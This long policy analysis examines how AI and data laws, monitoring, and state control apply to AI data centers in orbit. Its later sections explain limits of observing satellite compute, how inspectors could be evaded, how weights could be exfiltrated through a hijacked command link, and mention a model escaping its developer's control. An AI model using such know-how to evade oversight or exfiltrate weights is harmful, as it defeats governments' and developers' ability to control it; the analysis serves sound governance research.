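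As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be able to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report chips that had moved or shown signs of tampering. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill lapses if it doesn't become law by January 3. The requirement applies only to exports, so it wouldn't cover chips that an American company launched from the United States. For chips that are exported and then launched, Congress or BIS would have to define an authorized location for something that passes over dozens of countries a day. A list of permitted satellites and operators would make more sense than a list of permitted countries.

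## Whether AI and data protection laws depend on where computing happens

Export controls apply to the chip, so they can become less effective when a company launches it from its home country. Laws on AI models and personal data mostly depend on the company, the model or the customer instead. A legislature can base a duty on the location of a facility, the identity and size of a developer, the compute used in training, the market where the developer sells, or the person whose data a computer processes. Moving the computers to orbit changes only the location of the facility.

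| Law or rule | Main trigger | Does orbit change the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Only if a data center was the sole link |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as California; registration also needs a link to Illinois | Only for registration, if a data center was the sole link |
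| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Sale in the EU; more duties above 10^25 operations | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A business presence in the EU, or customers or monitored people there | Rarely; EU registration of a satellite might add duties |
| US state laws on data breaches | Residence of the people affected | No |
| GDPR limits on transfers abroad | A recipient outside the EU | Usually not |
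| Data localization | Country where the data is stored | Yes, orbit probably breaks the rule |
| US warrants for customers' data | The provider's control of the data | No |
| EU energy reporting | A large data center in a member state | Yes, the duty disappears |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Neither definition mentions California or where the model was trained.

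A big company therefore couldn't avoid the heavier duties by having a small subsidiary train the model on satellites. An independent startup with billions in investment but little revenue could avoid them, whether it trained the model in orbit or on the ground.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights, which would include any weights they kept on satellites. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so a developer that never sold its model would still have duties. A company that only rents out satellites has no duties under the law. If Anthropic trained a model on SpaceX's satellites, SB 53 would apply to Anthropic for that model.

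The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law in many respects, but the Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so selling a bank in Manhattan access to a model almost certainly counts, wherever the chips are.

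Under the clause, the location of computing matters in one unusual case. Suppose a Texas company trains a model in a Buffalo data center, uses it only internally and has no staff or customers in New York. The data center is the company's only link to the state, so moving the work to orbit would take the model outside the act. Moving it to Pennsylvania would have the same effect and cost much less.

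The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no general clause on geographic scope. Only its registration duty refers to developing, deploying or operating a model in Illinois. That difference could cause trouble for the state, because Illinois courts presume that a statute has no effect outside Illinois unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A developer could argue that the legislature knew how to mention Illinois and didn't do so for the other duties. The state could reply that selling a model to people in Illinois is conduct in Illinois. The dispute would be about the developer's ties to the state, and the location of its chips would matter little.

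SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires an independent annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement, which starts in 2028, is a useful test of Loring's claim that AI governance assumes systems can be audited and that this assumption fails in orbit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. This requires documents, risk assessments and access to staff, all of which are available in offices. Checking which weights a satellite was running would be harder, but the act doesn't require that check for data centers on the ground either.

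### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Article 2, amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The EU amended the act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses and to clarify other provisions, according to Cooley (2026). This part of Article 2 kept its 2024 wording.

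The EU AI Act's drafters clearly expected companies to train models outside the EU. The act requires every model provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble extends this to providers that copied works for training in another jurisdiction. For AI systems built on these models, Article 2, as adopted in 2024, also covers foreign companies if people use the systems' output in the EU.

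Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have further duties, including securing both the model and its "physical infrastructure". Because this duty falls on the provider, not on the owner of a site in Europe, it should apply to satellites too. A provider would have to protect the links that carry commands to its satellites, just as it would control entry to a data center.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. To evaluate a model, the Commission can use the AI Act to request access through a programming interface or the source code, neither of which requires a visit to the hardware.

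### A model trained in orbit and sold in California and the EU

Suppose a Texas company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model on AI1 satellites that the United States has registered. At 40% of the 2.5 exaflops that Nvidia quotes for the rack going into AI1, each satellite would perform 10^18 operations per second. The number needed to pass the American threshold in 30 days is

10^26 ÷ (10^18 × 2,592,000 seconds) ≈ 39 satellites

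Four satellites would pass the EU threshold in the same time. The calculation assumes the lasers between satellites are fast enough, which is doubtful for now. It also uses four-bit arithmetic, but the American statutes count operations regardless of precision.

Under California law, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It then needs a published safety framework, and it can't punish its safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Under EU law, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10^25 operations.

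A company that trains a model in orbit has to publish a transparency report for California, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, before it sells access. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, evaluate the model for systemic risks, and prepare technical documentation that includes the compute and energy used in training. A company that moved to orbit to avoid Europe's electricity rules would therefore still have to estimate the model's energy use.

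If the model later escapes the company's control and someone is injured, California requires the company to report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The EU also requires the company to report serious incidents without undue delay. California could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's 3% limit on fines would come to $60 million.

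These duties would be the same if the company had used a data center in Texas. It could avoid most of the EU duties by staying out of the European market. To avoid California's, it would probably need to have no customers or operations there. SB 53 is worded broadly, but the Constitution limits California's ability to sue companies that have no connection to the state. Few leading developers could afford to give up either market.

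### Data protection and Article 3(3)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies on any of four grounds. *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* (Giannoni-Crystal, 2026), by a lawyer who advises aerospace companies, applies each of them to data centers in orbit.

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR covers data processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in the GDPR's predecessor broadly, holding that it covered Google's search business in the United States because that business was closely tied to the activities of a Spanish subsidiary. Article 3(2) covers companies without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. A chatbot with German subscribers would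 fall under one of these provisions whether it ran in orbit or in Virginia.

Article 3(3) covers a company that isn't established in the EU but is "in a place where Member State law applies by virtue of public international law". European regulators apply it to embassies, consulates and ships registered in a member state. Giannoni-Crystal argues that it could also cover a data center on a satellite registered by a member state, because that state keeps jurisdiction over the satellite. Under the International Space Station agreement, each partner similarly keeps jurisdiction over its own modules.

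The comparison with a ship is good because registration takes the place of territory in both cases. But Article 3(3) refers to the location of the controller, the company or person who decides why and how to use the data. A cruise line can make those decisions on board a ship, while a satellite's operator and customers make them on Earth. The Court of Justice hasn't interpreted the provision.

The answer would matter most to customers with no other link to Europe. For example, if Giannoni-Crystal is right, a Brazilian bank that processes its Brazilian customers' data on a satellite registered in Luxembourg would have to comply with the GDPR for that work. A satellite operator based in Luxembourg already has its own duties as the bank's data processor, including keeping the data secure. Article 3(3) would therefore give the EU more authority in orbit, and might lead some foreign customers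 to avoid European satellites.

American state laws on data breaches usually depend on where the affected people live. A company that loses New Yorkers' private information from a satellite has to notify them just as if it had lost the information from an office in Ohio.

### The claim that data laws change as a satellite passes overhead

In *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the orbital computing startup Aetherflux, describes an American bank whose fraud-detection model runs on a satellite passing over a country under US sanctions. Yaffe writes that the satellite's position alone may mean the bank has exported its data.

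The space treaties give countries no sovereignty over satellites above them, so the claim would need support in the data laws. The GDPR doesn't support it. Article 3(1) applies "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not", although Loring writes that the GDPR's reach depends partly on where processing occurs. China's and India's privacy laws cover processing inside each country's territory, which doesn't include a satellite at 500 kilometers. They also cover foreign companies that serve people in the country, wherever the computers are.

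Data protection duties would make little sense if they changed with the satellite's position. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours after learning of a serious breach to notify regulators. A satellite at 650 kilometers would circle the Earth about 44 times in that time. A law that applied only while the satellite was overhead would start and stop applying dozens of times before the deadline.

Loring also asks what happens if the satellite has no contact with the ground within those 72 hours. The company, not the satellite, has to send the notice, and the 72 hours don't start until the company learns of the breach. Contact is also much more frequent than in this scenario, and even the small research satellite BUPT-2 can reach the ground several times a day.

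If a company uses satellite images to track the movements of people in Lyon, the GDPR may apply because the company is monitoring people in the EU. The company's duties would be the same even if the satellite took the images at an angle while passing over Switzerland.

### Rules that do depend on place

Some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders. William Tanenbaum and Robert Rosenberg, lawyers at Moses & Singer, warn in *Legal Issues for Data Professionals* that a customer could break such rules without knowing it if its AI provider processed the data in orbit. India's central bank, for example, requires payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy within a day.

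A payment company could perhaps use a satellite for quick fraud checks under that rule, but it couldn't keep its records there. Registering the satellite in India might not help, because the rule refers to India, not Indian jurisdiction. The central bank could decide to treat an Indian satellite as part of India, but until it does, localization gives companies a reason to use data centers on the ground.

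**Transfers out of the EU.** The GDPR allows companies to send personal data to a third country only under certain conditions, such as an EU finding that the country protects data adequately or a contract with approved safeguards. Lupi and de Sá e Frade ask whether processing Europeans' data on a satellite registered outside the EU counts as such a transfer. They think the required safeguards could be hard to apply to automatic, real-time processing.

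Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, define a transfer by the location of the company that receives the data, not the server. A German hospital that sends records to SpaceX is transferring them to an American company, whether SpaceX processes them in Texas or in orbit. If the hospital uses a Luxembourg operator, there is no transfer unless the operator passes the data to someone outside the EU. But the guidelines don't discuss satellites, and a court could disagree with them.

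The proposed EU Space Act could make registration much more important. Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe a draft of Article 27 under which the companies that first process data from space could provide it in the EU only if it came from satellites in an EU register. The draft appears to define such data broadly, as data received from outer space. Legislators probably had satellite images in mind, but an answer from a chatbot running in orbit could also fit that definition. If it did, SpaceX would have to add its satellites to the EU register before selling their output in the EU. The text could still change before it becomes law.

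**Search warrants.** A US federal judge can usually authorize a physical search only within the judge's own district, and a satellite isn't in any district. The rules make exceptions for places such as American diplomatic buildings abroad but don't mention spacecraft. This wouldn't matter for most investigations, because police can serve a warrant on the company that holds a customer's data.

Location was once an obstacle to these warrants too. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over a customer's emails from a server in Ireland. Congress changed the law two years later with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies to produce data they control whether it is "within or outside of the United States". That wording covers data in orbit whether or not a satellite counts as foreign. The EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence also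 applies regardless of where the data is.

Tanenbaum and Rosenberg raise a more practical problem, which is that an operator being sued could tell the court that it cannot retrieve any training data, logs or saved versions of a model that exist only on a satellite. A judge would probably doubt this if the operator sends commands to the satellite every day, although copying very large files could take a long time. Because operators plan to let old satellites burn up, a court order to preserve evidence would also have to reach the operator before it disposes of the satellite.

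EU countries must require data centers on their territory to publish their energy use if the computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts. The rule does not cover orbital data centers, whatever their size. This gap matters less because the rule is mainly meant to help governments manage energy use, and satellites with their own solar panels take nothing from Europe's grid.

Security rules often depend on who the company or its customers are. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act could apply when a European bank relies on an orbital data center. The act requires the bank's contract to name the regions or countries where its provider will process data. Low Earth orbit is not a region or country in that sense, so regulators would have to say what the contract should name instead. They might accept the country of registration and the locations of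 the ground stations.

### What the statutes can't settle

No court appears to have applied any of these laws to computing in orbit. Courts have had little opportunity to, since orbital computing has barely begun and New York's and Illinois's laws aren't yet in force. Lupi and de Sá e Frade call the interaction between the EU's space, data and AI rules "still largely untested". A law's wording is strong evidence of how a court would rule when it covers a case directly, as Article 2 of the AI Act does for a foreign company selling a model in Europe. The wording is much weaker evidence for Article 3(3) of the GDPR, where the result depends on how far a judge would take the comparison with ships.

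The state laws could also fail for reasons unrelated to orbit. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. An act of Congress replacing the state laws would free far more developers from them than moving computing to orbit could.

Even when data centers are on the ground, a clear legal duty may be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its processing of Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Giannoni-Crystal reports that DeepSeek's website stayed available and the case stalled. OpenAI initially cooperated with the same regulator, but a court in Rome overturned its €15 million fine in March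 2026.

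## Whether governments could monitor and cut off computing in orbit

Italy struggled to enforce its order against DeepSeek because it couldn't reach the company. When computing is in orbit, a government can't reach the hardware either, though it can spot orbiting hardware more easily than a hidden data center on the ground.

### What telescopes and radar can measure

About once an hour, SpaceX publishes new, precise forecasts of its satellites' positions on Space-Track, the US military's public catalog of objects in orbit. It told the FCC it would do the same for Starmind. Other governments can check the forecasts with their own radar and telescopes. For the sake of astronomers, the company aims to make the satellites as faint as magnitude 7, which is slightly too dim for the naked eye but still visible through binoculars.

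Small data centers on the ground are much easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a site would have to be before an international AI agreement became unenforceable, and conclude that searches for hidden sites would fail first. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but the smaller a site is below that size, the more it looks like an ordinary building. An AI1 satellite would draw only about an eightieth of 10 megawatts, but in orbit there are no ordinary buildings to mistake it for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would also struggle to find data centers under water.

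Outside observation is useful even when nobody is hiding anything. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of sites on the ground didn't always match what companies had announced. Observers could similarly check claims about a constellation by counting its satellites.

Governments could also count launches. Nobody can hide a Starship launch, and the rocket's payload limits how much computing each flight can add. At the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX advertises for AI1, a 150-ton load would add 10.5 megawatts. With Forethought's heavier satellites, the same load would add about 3.7 megawatts.

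An operator could still disguise what a satellite is for, for example by putting AI chips next to the radio equipment on a Starlink V3 internet satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors can learn little from a data center's total power use if other power-hungry work shares the building. The same would be true of a satellite that handled both internet traffic and AI computing. A 60-kilogram satellite with one H100, like Starcloud-1, would be even harder to pick out, but an operator would need 10,000 of them to match a 10-megawatt site.

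### From a solar array to a number of chips

AI1 would fly at about 600 kilometers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*. At that distance, atmospheric blur usually limits a telescope on the ground to details of about three meters, which is enough to measure a 70-meter wingspan but not the width of a narrow panel. Radars built to image satellites can resolve details well under a meter across.

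Suppose such a radar shows 400 square meters of solar panel. At the 250 watts per square meter that Quartz reported for AI1, the array yields 100 kilowatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so if every watt went to the chips, the satellite could run at most

100,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 143 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion works out at one kilowatt per H100, which would reduce the number to 100. To be safe, an inspector would keep the higher figure and assume that all 143 chips ran at their rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second for a whole year, or 31.6 million seconds:

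143 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 4.5 × 10^24 operations

That is less than half of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. But the inspector can't see which chips are on board. The Rubin rack that Nvidia is adapting for AI1 performs 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second in training and uses about 120 kilowatts. Scaled down to 100 kilowatts, it gives very different limits:

| Chips assumed | Maximum number | Maximum operations per year |
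|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 143 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Rubin, four-bit numbers | 60 | 6.6 × 10^25 |

The second satellite has fewer than half as many chips but could perform 15 times as many operations, partly because arithmetic with shorter numbers takes less energy. To calculate an upper bound on operations, analysts therefore have to assume the satellite carries the most efficient chip available on the day of launch.

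The power estimate is uncertain too. Forethought's and van Berkel's estimates for Starlink V3's array differ by a factor of two. A reader commented on Forethought's study that even its lower estimate, 50 kilowatts, was 2.5 times Musk's own figure, which would put Musk's figure at 20 kilowatts. Forethought replied that its number was consistent with SpaceX's specifications if the satellite moved to an orbit with constant sunlight.

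Older solar arrays produce even less power per square meter. The International Space Station's arrays cover about half a football field and produce about 100 kilowatts on average, according to Michigan Public (2026). That is less than 40 watts per square meter, because the station spends part of each orbit in shadow and many of its solar cells are old.

An array's area is therefore better for estimating the most power a satellite could have than for estimating how much it uses. With cells that convert 30% of sunlight, the satellite with the 400-square-meter array could have as much as 163 kilowatts. In principle, an infrared telescope could narrow the range. Nearly all the power that chips use leaves through the radiators as heat, so unusually cold radiators would suggest that the chips were idle.

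### Why inspection has to come before launch

None of these measurements reveals which model is running. A satellite using 100 kilowatts to train a model to design pathogens would look the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. Its traffic would be hard to intercept because lasers send data in narrow beams, and the operator would probably encrypt the data.

For data centers on the ground, Koopmanschap and Barten describe checks that mostly depend on getting close to the chips. Inspectors would visit, install cameras that the owner can't tamper with, and measure electricity use and network traffic. They would also repeat some of the work the company had declared to see whether the results matched.

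Inspectors could check a satellite's declared work by repeating it on identical chips on Earth. They would use the meters and cameras to check that the company had declared everything. Somebody would have to install that equipment, count the chips and seal the computer before the satellite left the factory. After launch, another spacecraft could approach and photograph the radiators and antennas, but it couldn't inspect the software.

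One advantage of orbit for this kind of monitoring is that nobody can touch a sealed meter there, whereas the owner of a ground data center could spend months trying to open or bypass one. A satellite's owner could still attack the meter with software, and after launch, inspectors couldn't reach any chip they had missed. Operators can also load new models after launch, so counting chips would be of little use without the meters.

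Military involvement would make inspections harder to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn secrets. That separation may not last in orbit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that large-scale computing in space would probably depend on protection from the US Space Force. NSDPI lists possible military and intelligence uses for American orbital computing, such as analyzing images and intercepted signals, and describes China's Three-Body constellation as part of a military strategy. Each government would be reluctant to let the other's inspectors examine such satellites.

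### Where a state could intervene

A government doesn't need to know what a satellite is computing to stop it, but most of the available methods are slow or depend on the operator's nationality. The table compares these methods for an ordinary commercial constellation, one that sends answers straight to its users, and one owned by a hostile state with its own rockets.

| Point of control | Time to take effect | If satellites serve users directly | Against a hostile state |
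|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Years | Still works | Limits new satellites if the state needs foreign chips or equipment |
| Launch | Years | Still works | Fails |
| Radio licences | Weeks or months | Still works for radio links | Fails outside the regulator's own territory |
| Ground stations | Hours or days | Can't block answers; may still block commands | Works only for stations in other countries |
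| Company and staff | Hours or days | Still works | Fails |
| Payments | Days or weeks | Still works for paid services | Affects only foreign customers |
| Replacement satellites | About five years | Still works | Fails unless the state needs foreign chips |

**Chip supply.** Koopmanschap and Barten think chips are easier to control at the factory than to find later. They point to TSMC's factories, ASML's machines, the packaging that joins processors to their memory, which TSMC also dominates, and high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A government with influence over these companies could stop an operator from equipping new satellites, whoever launched them. SpaceX plans to make its own AI chips in a factory it will share with Tesla. That would reduce its dependence on Nvidia and TSMC, but an advanced factory would still need ASML's machines.

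An operator that loses access to Starship has few other ways to launch. China's Long March 9, which would carry 150 tons, isn't due to fly until between 2030 and 2033, according to Forethought. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. Many poorer countries have no rockets, as The Space Review notes. A commenter on Forethought's study argued that regulation favors building on the ground, where a developer can choose a jurisdiction with favorable rules, because for launch and radio licences "you basically only have one choice".

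A ban on launches could prevent a constellation from growing, but it would be useless in an emergency because it wouldn't switch off the satellites already in orbit. If their ages were evenly spread and each lasted five years, the constellation would lose a fifth of its original satellites each year and half in two and a half years. The operator could slow this decline by keeping old satellites in service. In its replies to readers, Forethought estimated that only about 1.1% of Starlink's V2 satellites had failed three years into their five-year lives.

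The fastest way for a government to cut off computing in orbit is to order the operator to shut the computers down. At a data center on the ground, officials can cut the power to every chip from one point, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on as a last resort. This wouldn't work for a constellation, because one gigawatt of AI1 satellites would have about 8,300 separate power supplies. Somebody would have to send each satellite a command, and only the operator has the codes, so the government would need either the cooperation of the company's staff or control of its systems.

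An order to the company is also the most precise method, because it could stop one model or one customer while leaving the rest of the constellation running. Revoking a radio licence is much less precise, and it would make transmissions illegal without physically stopping them. Satellites that normally communicate by laser might be unaffected.

**Ground stations.** Closing the stations that send commands and receive results would quickly cut off an isolated constellation. If the satellites could relay their traffic through another network, such as Starlink, officials would also have to close that network's stations or order its operator to refuse the traffic. NSDPI suggests that a spacecraft could also physically carry the results of a training run back to Earth, which would be slow but secure. That might work for a finished model, but not for a chatbot, which has to reply to users quickly.

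China's ground stations abroad give their host governments a little influence over its satellites. According to NSDPI, China has negotiated 26 space cooperation agreements to set up 18 tracking and command stations in other countries. A host could close its station, which would reduce how often China could contact its satellites directly. But China could still send commands from its own territory and relay them between satellites.

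**Payments.** Banks and card companies could refuse to handle customers' payments to an operator under sanctions. This would hurt a commercial service that depended on foreign subscribers. It would have little effect on a free service, and none on satellites used by an army.

### When satellites serve users directly

Starlink can already deliver data to a customer's dish without a ground station in that customer's country. If Starmind's answers traveled the same way, the local government couldn't have its internet providers filter them. It could still ban the dishes, block payments or try to jam the signals.

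Jamming has had mixed results. Forethought reports that Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022 and SpaceX largely defeated the attempt by changing its software. In 2026, Iran combined jamming on several frequency bands with false GPS signals, and more than 80% of the data packets sent through Starlink failed to arrive. SpaceX reduced the losses to about 10% in some areas but didn't fully restore the service.

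Jamming would disrupt a chatbot less than most other services. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes of text, which fits into three ordinary internet packets. If 80% of packets were lost, each would need an average of five attempts, so the answer would arrive a little late. The same losses would make a video call impossible. To keep its people from using an AI model in orbit, a government would have to block the signal almost completely or find their satellite dishes.

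### Security of model weights in orbit

A satellite's distance keeps away thieves as well as inspectors. Forethought bases its security analysis on a framework from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A site at the framework's top level, SL-5, could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. No data center has reached SL-5, and a task force working on the standard expects this to take at least five years and a lot of government help.

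Two of the hardest threats to stop are employees who turn against their company and intruders who get physical access to the machines. A satellite has no staff on board, no maintenance visits and no USB ports. Forethought concludes that orbit removes both threats "almost entirely" and that model weights would be substantially harder to steal from a satellite than from a building.

This is true of the satellite itself, but the engineers who command it are still insiders. Forethought calls the ground segment the weak link. In 2022, attackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through a weakness in the company's ground network. Satellites are also vulnerable during assembly, when somebody could add a hidden device or tamper with the software.

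Forethought suggests launching satellites without any weights, then either training the model in space or uploading it over an encrypted link, and never sending the weights back down. If the model is uploaded, a thief could still steal the copy that the developer keeps on the ground. Training in orbit could avoid having that copy, but training is the job orbital data centers are least suited to.

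An attacker who took over a satellite's command system could also copy a model to the ground quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 200-gigabit-per-second laser, the kind in Turyshev's one-megawatt design, could send that in 40 seconds. To prevent this, the operator could build in a limit on outgoing data that no command from the ground could override. But a busy satellite needs to send many legitimate answers, so a strict limit would also restrict its business.

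### What an attack could achieve

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to disable the computers involved. The methods range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Forethought judges that satellites would be easier to destroy than data centers on the ground, because they are easy to observe and have little protection against anti-satellite weapons.

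Disabling a constellation is much harder than destroying one satellite, however. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs in the low millions. In its median scenario, a gigawatt in orbit costs $35 billion, so an AI1-sized satellite of 120 kilowatts would cost about $4.2 million. At $20 million per missile, an attacker would spend $20 billion to destroy 1,000 satellites worth $4.2 billion. Those satellites would provide 120 megawatts of computing, about an eighth as much as a large ground site. A single station of several gigawatts would be a much better target, and NSDPI lists this vulnerability as one of the main arguments for constellations.

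Debris could do more damage than missiles. In the layout that SpaceX gave the FCC, each sun-synchronous ring has more than 11,000 satellites, and fragments released there could hit many of them. According to Forethought, debris has caused no confirmed failures in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation, and Starlink satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year. But satellites can avoid only tracked objects, and a deliberate attack could release huge numbers of fragments too small to track.

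A government that destroyed an orbital data center couldn't keep the fragments away from its own satellites or those of neutral countries. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that such an attack could disrupt weather forecasting, navigation and disaster response for years, and that the government attacked might mistake it for the start of a wider campaign against its satellites. The drone strikes on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel didn't create this risk of orbital debris because the targets were on the ground.

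A threat to create debris is therefore most believable from a state with few satellites to lose. It is least believable from the United States, which depends on satellites more than any other country and in 2022 declared a moratorium on destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Talks on a broader agreement have made little progress.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would be even less selective. The radiation could damage satellites of every country and linger for more than a year. Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite, according to FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute. A state might use such a weapon in a major war, but threatening to use it would be a poor way to stop one company's training run.

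Other weapons would leave no debris. China's Shijian-21 has already docked with another satellite and moved it to a different orbit, NSDPI reports. Forethought cites an American intelligence assessment that China is also developing high-powered microwave weapons, which could disable a satellite's electronics without breaking it apart. But an attacker would have to maneuver close to one target after another, while a single Starship could deliver about 30 replacements. Forethought thinks the defender has the advantage unless the attacker invests heavily.

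To disable thousands of satellites, an attacker would probably do better to hack the control center, or bomb it along with the launch pads and the satellite factory, than to attack the satellites themselves. Bombing those sites would mean attacking another country's territory, as bombing an ordinary data center would. Moving computers to orbit would therefore change the targets of such threats, but the threats would still be possible. A strike on the launch pads would take years to reduce the constellation's computing power, too slow to stop a training run that lasts a few months.

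### SpaceX as launcher, operator and AI developer

Dependence on SpaceX would make orbital computing easier for the US government to regulate. One company, with its headquarters and launch sites in the United States, would build, launch and operate most of the satellites. Rival operators would have to rely on SpaceX to launch theirs, so officials could check every satellite at a few sites. To regulate data centers on the ground, officials would have to deal with many companies, landlords and power suppliers.

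The same position gives SpaceX power over its rivals. Tokos points out that Starlink's main competitors, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already rely on SpaceX launches. Once Starship is fully reusable, Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years. During that time, SpaceX could afford to build orbital data centers at a loss to establish itself before competitors had comparable rockets.

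An AI company that put its models on its own satellites would then depend on SpaceX, a competitor, to launch every replacement. SpaceX could harm the company without refusing to launch them, by delaying launches or raising prices. If the satellites lasted five years, a one-year delay in launching replacements would shrink the constellation by about a fifth. Competition law might forbid some of this, but an investigation could easily take longer than the delay.

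Governments depend on SpaceX too. In September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring the Dragon capsule that NASA uses to carry astronauts. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. An administration that needed SpaceX to launch its astronauts and military satellites would disrupt its own programs if it suspended the company's launch licence over an AI rule, though it could still fine the company or go to court.

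Tokos cites researchers who compare this situation to the chartered trading companies of the 17th century, which used gaps in regulation to dominate infrastructure and influence diplomacy. The comparison exaggerates SpaceX's independence, since the East India Company had its own army and ruled territory, while SpaceX needs federal permission for every launch. It is more apt from the perspective of other governments. If their companies or public services came to rely on Starmind, those governments would depend on decisions by SpaceX and Washington, and few could influence either.

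SpaceX's plan to make its own chips could weaken oversight in another way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' records to uncover hidden data centers. If Nvidia sells 72,000 chips for satellites, a regulator can compare Nvidia's sales records with the launch company's cargo lists and the operator's reports. If SpaceX made the chips itself, it would write all three sets of records. Officials could still audit the factory and watch the launches, but they would have no independent company's records to compare with SpaceX's.

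## What earlier attempts to move beyond a state's reach show

Shipowners, internet entrepreneurs and satellite companies have tried to avoid government control, either by leaving a state's territory or by registering in another country. Some attempts worked for decades, while others failed within a few years.

### Flags of convenience

A ship on the high seas is subject mainly to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, much as a satellite is subject to those of its state of registry. In the 1920s, American owners began registering passenger ships in Panama, partly so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners followed to save on taxes and wages and to avoid safety rules. Panama, Liberia and several other countries now run open registries, which accept foreign owners' ships for a fee.

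Article 91 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, as a 1958 treaty did. Neither treaty defines the link. Governments negotiated a definition in 1986, but too few ratified that agreement for it to take effect. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea weakened the rule further in a case about a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The tribunal held that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries can't use it to challenge a ship's registration.

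The rule has done little to stop the practice. The German shipping research institute ISL reports in *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* that the ten largest open registries hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, and Liberia's alone holds 18.1%. Only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, although Greek companies own one of the largest fleets in the world.

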